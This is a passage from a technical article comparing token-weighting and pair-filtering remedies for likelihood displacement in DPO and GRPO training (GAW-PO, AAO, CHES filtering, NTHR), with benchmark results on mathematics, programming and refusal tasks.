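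The paper's examples suggest that the weights tend to be highest where an error begins and lower on the tokens that follow from it. In one rejected record, the model invents a drug combination. The first tokens of the invented names have high weights, and the tokens that complete those names have low ones. By the same logic, the second 71 in the running example should get a smaller penalty than the first.

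Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on general preference data and tested it on 11 benchmarks. With β at 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% and DPO 41.0%. This comparison favours GAW-PO because it used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while DPO used 2 × 10⁻⁶. In a second, fairer experiment, both methods used 10⁻⁵. As β fell from 0.2 to 0.002, DPO did best at about 0.02 and had lost almost all its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average, 47.8%, at the smallest β.

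At that β, a modelled preference of 0.9 requires a margin of about 1,100 nats, so DPO's push hardly fades during training. A likelihood component that lasts equally long could plausibly keep such a run stable. To separate this effect from the choice of tokens, the researchers trained two controls. One gave every rejected token the weight 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1:

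| Benchmark, β = 0.002 | Before training (%) | GAW-PO | Same weight for all | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.7 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Omega 500 (mathematics) | 11.5 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 68.8 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

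Choosing which tokens to weight made no difference in mathematics. A uniform weight of 0.489, which amounts to DPO at about half strength plus a likelihood term of nearly equal strength, with k at about 2, did as well as the gradient-based weights. The choice mattered more in programming. On HumanEval+, both controls, uniform and random weights, left the model worse than before training. On LiveCodeBench, they improved it from 20.3% to 28.0% and 26.2% respectively, compared with 30.0% for GAW-PO. The data were ordinary preference pairs, and nothing in the paper indicates how many were close pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The result therefore supports weakening the penalty in general but doesn't test the tail argument.

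Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), reduce the weight of shared content in both answers. They compare each token's input embedding, the vector that represents it before the model takes any context into account, with those of all the tokens in the other answer. A token with a close match gets the weight (1 − S)², where S is its similarity score. A token with no close match gets 1 + S, and those in between keep a weight of 1. The thresholds come from a small network trained along with the model. (The printed formula would give every token a score of 1, because it rescales each token's similarities by their own maximum. The code presumably rescales over the whole answer.)

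A token that occurs in both solutions has an S of 1 and a weight of 0. In the running example, this removes every shared token from the preference loss. This doesn't help the prefix, because its two gradients already cancel under DPO. But the shared words in the tail no longer lose probability directly, and the loss still compares 69 with 71.

The method can fail on numbers because it ignores context. If the incorrect solution contains 84 − 15 = 84, the weight of the wrong result falls to 0 because 84 also appears in the correct solution, as the product of 7 and 12. Dutulescu and colleagues make the same criticism with a different example. The embeddings of 69 and 71 may also be so similar that the method treats the two numbers as shared content and reduces the signal it should keep.

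AAO also has an auxiliary loss that rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen answer. If its gradient reaches the language model and not just the small network, this loss acts as another likelihood term and would raise the probability of the prefix. Li and colleagues tested the method on chat and safety. Starting from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, AAO won 41.0% of comparisons on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, against 26.0% for DPO and 25.4% for DPO with random weights. Dutulescu and colleagues later ran it on mathematics, with fixed thresholds and the same learning rate as their DPO baseline, and found no advantage. It scored 68.6% on MATH, against 68.7% for DPO. Of the three other mathematics benchmarks, it was slightly ahead on one and slightly behind on two.

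### Discarding pairs with high CHES scores

Razin and colleagues keep the DPO loss and remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. They tried this on the refusal task, using the length-corrected CHES score to select pairs. Plain DPO had lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, and had also lowered that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as described earlier. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores avoided these drops and raised refusal rates more than the added likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

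These results come from training on refusals, not mathematics. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was making one refusal less likely while it was supposed to teach the model to refuse. Most high-scoring pairs had two refusals or two harmful answers. Pairs with one of each tended to score low and survived the filter. Pairs of math solutions differ in an important way, because they always contain one correct and one incorrect solution, however similar the wording.

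Filtering also protects no zone within the pairs that remain, where DPO still does not directly train the prefix and the tail can still lose probability. Even after filtering, the chosen refusals became less probable, while the models refused more often. For arithmetic, the filter might keep or discard the running example almost arbitrarily, since solutions of equal length have a CHES score near zero, whatever the tail contains. Discarding 85% or more of the data would also hurt training if the close pairs are the ones that show the model its own mistakes.

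### The same problem in GRPO

Penalizing incorrect solutions can also hold back correct ones in GRPO, which has no fixed pairs and no chosen or rejected answer. Deng and colleagues call this "lazy likelihood displacement": a correct solution loses probability or gains less than a small threshold. They show that when rewards are simply 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, GRPO compares the two groups of solutions in much the way that DPO compares two answers. If a share p of the sampled solutions is correct, the weights are

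each correct solution: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p))

each incorrect solution: −p / √(p(1 − p))

The penalty on an incorrect solution is largest when the model usually gets the problem right. If seven of eight solutions are correct, the incorrect one has seven times the weight of each correct one. It is also likely to share much of its reasoning with them, because a model that usually solves a problem often fails because of a small mistake near the end.

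The obvious remedy is to drop the penalties and train only on correct solutions. In the one-step tests described earlier, this often made the correct solutions gain more probability, although for some problems they gained more when the incorrect ones were penalized. But when Deng and colleagues trained Qwen-Math-1.5B only on correct solutions from MATH, its average score was 1.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary GRPO, so some of the information in the incorrect solutions must have been useful.

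Their method, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), keeps the penalties but weakens them on selected tokens. For each token in an incorrect solution, it estimates how much a penalty there would lower the probability of the correct solutions in the same group. The estimate adds up, over all the tokens of a correct solution,

similarity of prediction errors × inner product of hidden states

This is the output-layer part of the gradient inner product, and it keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to one. It serves the same purpose as the score in GAW-PO but doesn't require a separate gradient for every token. Since GRPO samples new solutions throughout training, the method can compare against current correct solutions, whereas GAW-PO computes its weights only once.

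The tokens with the highest estimates often belonged to key reasoning steps that the correct solutions also contained. In the running example, 7 × 12 = 84 would be such a step. If all eight solutions open with it, weakening the penalty on the incorrect solution leaves a net upward push on that step, as in DPO. If only one of the seven correct solutions shares the incorrect solution's opening, GRPO would still push that opening down unless the penalty on its tokens shrank to about 14% of its normal size.

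Deng and colleagues report that NTHR reduced the displacement in one-step tests and consistently improved on GRPO in mathematics benchmarks, with models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They also compared NTHR with dropping tokens at random. This control matters because GAW-PO's random weights did as well as its chosen ones in mathematics. The two findings come from different settings, however. NTHR weakens penalties on the model's own recent attempts at the same problem, where a correct step in a failed solution is easy to match with one in a successful solution. GAW-PO's training data were general preference pairs.
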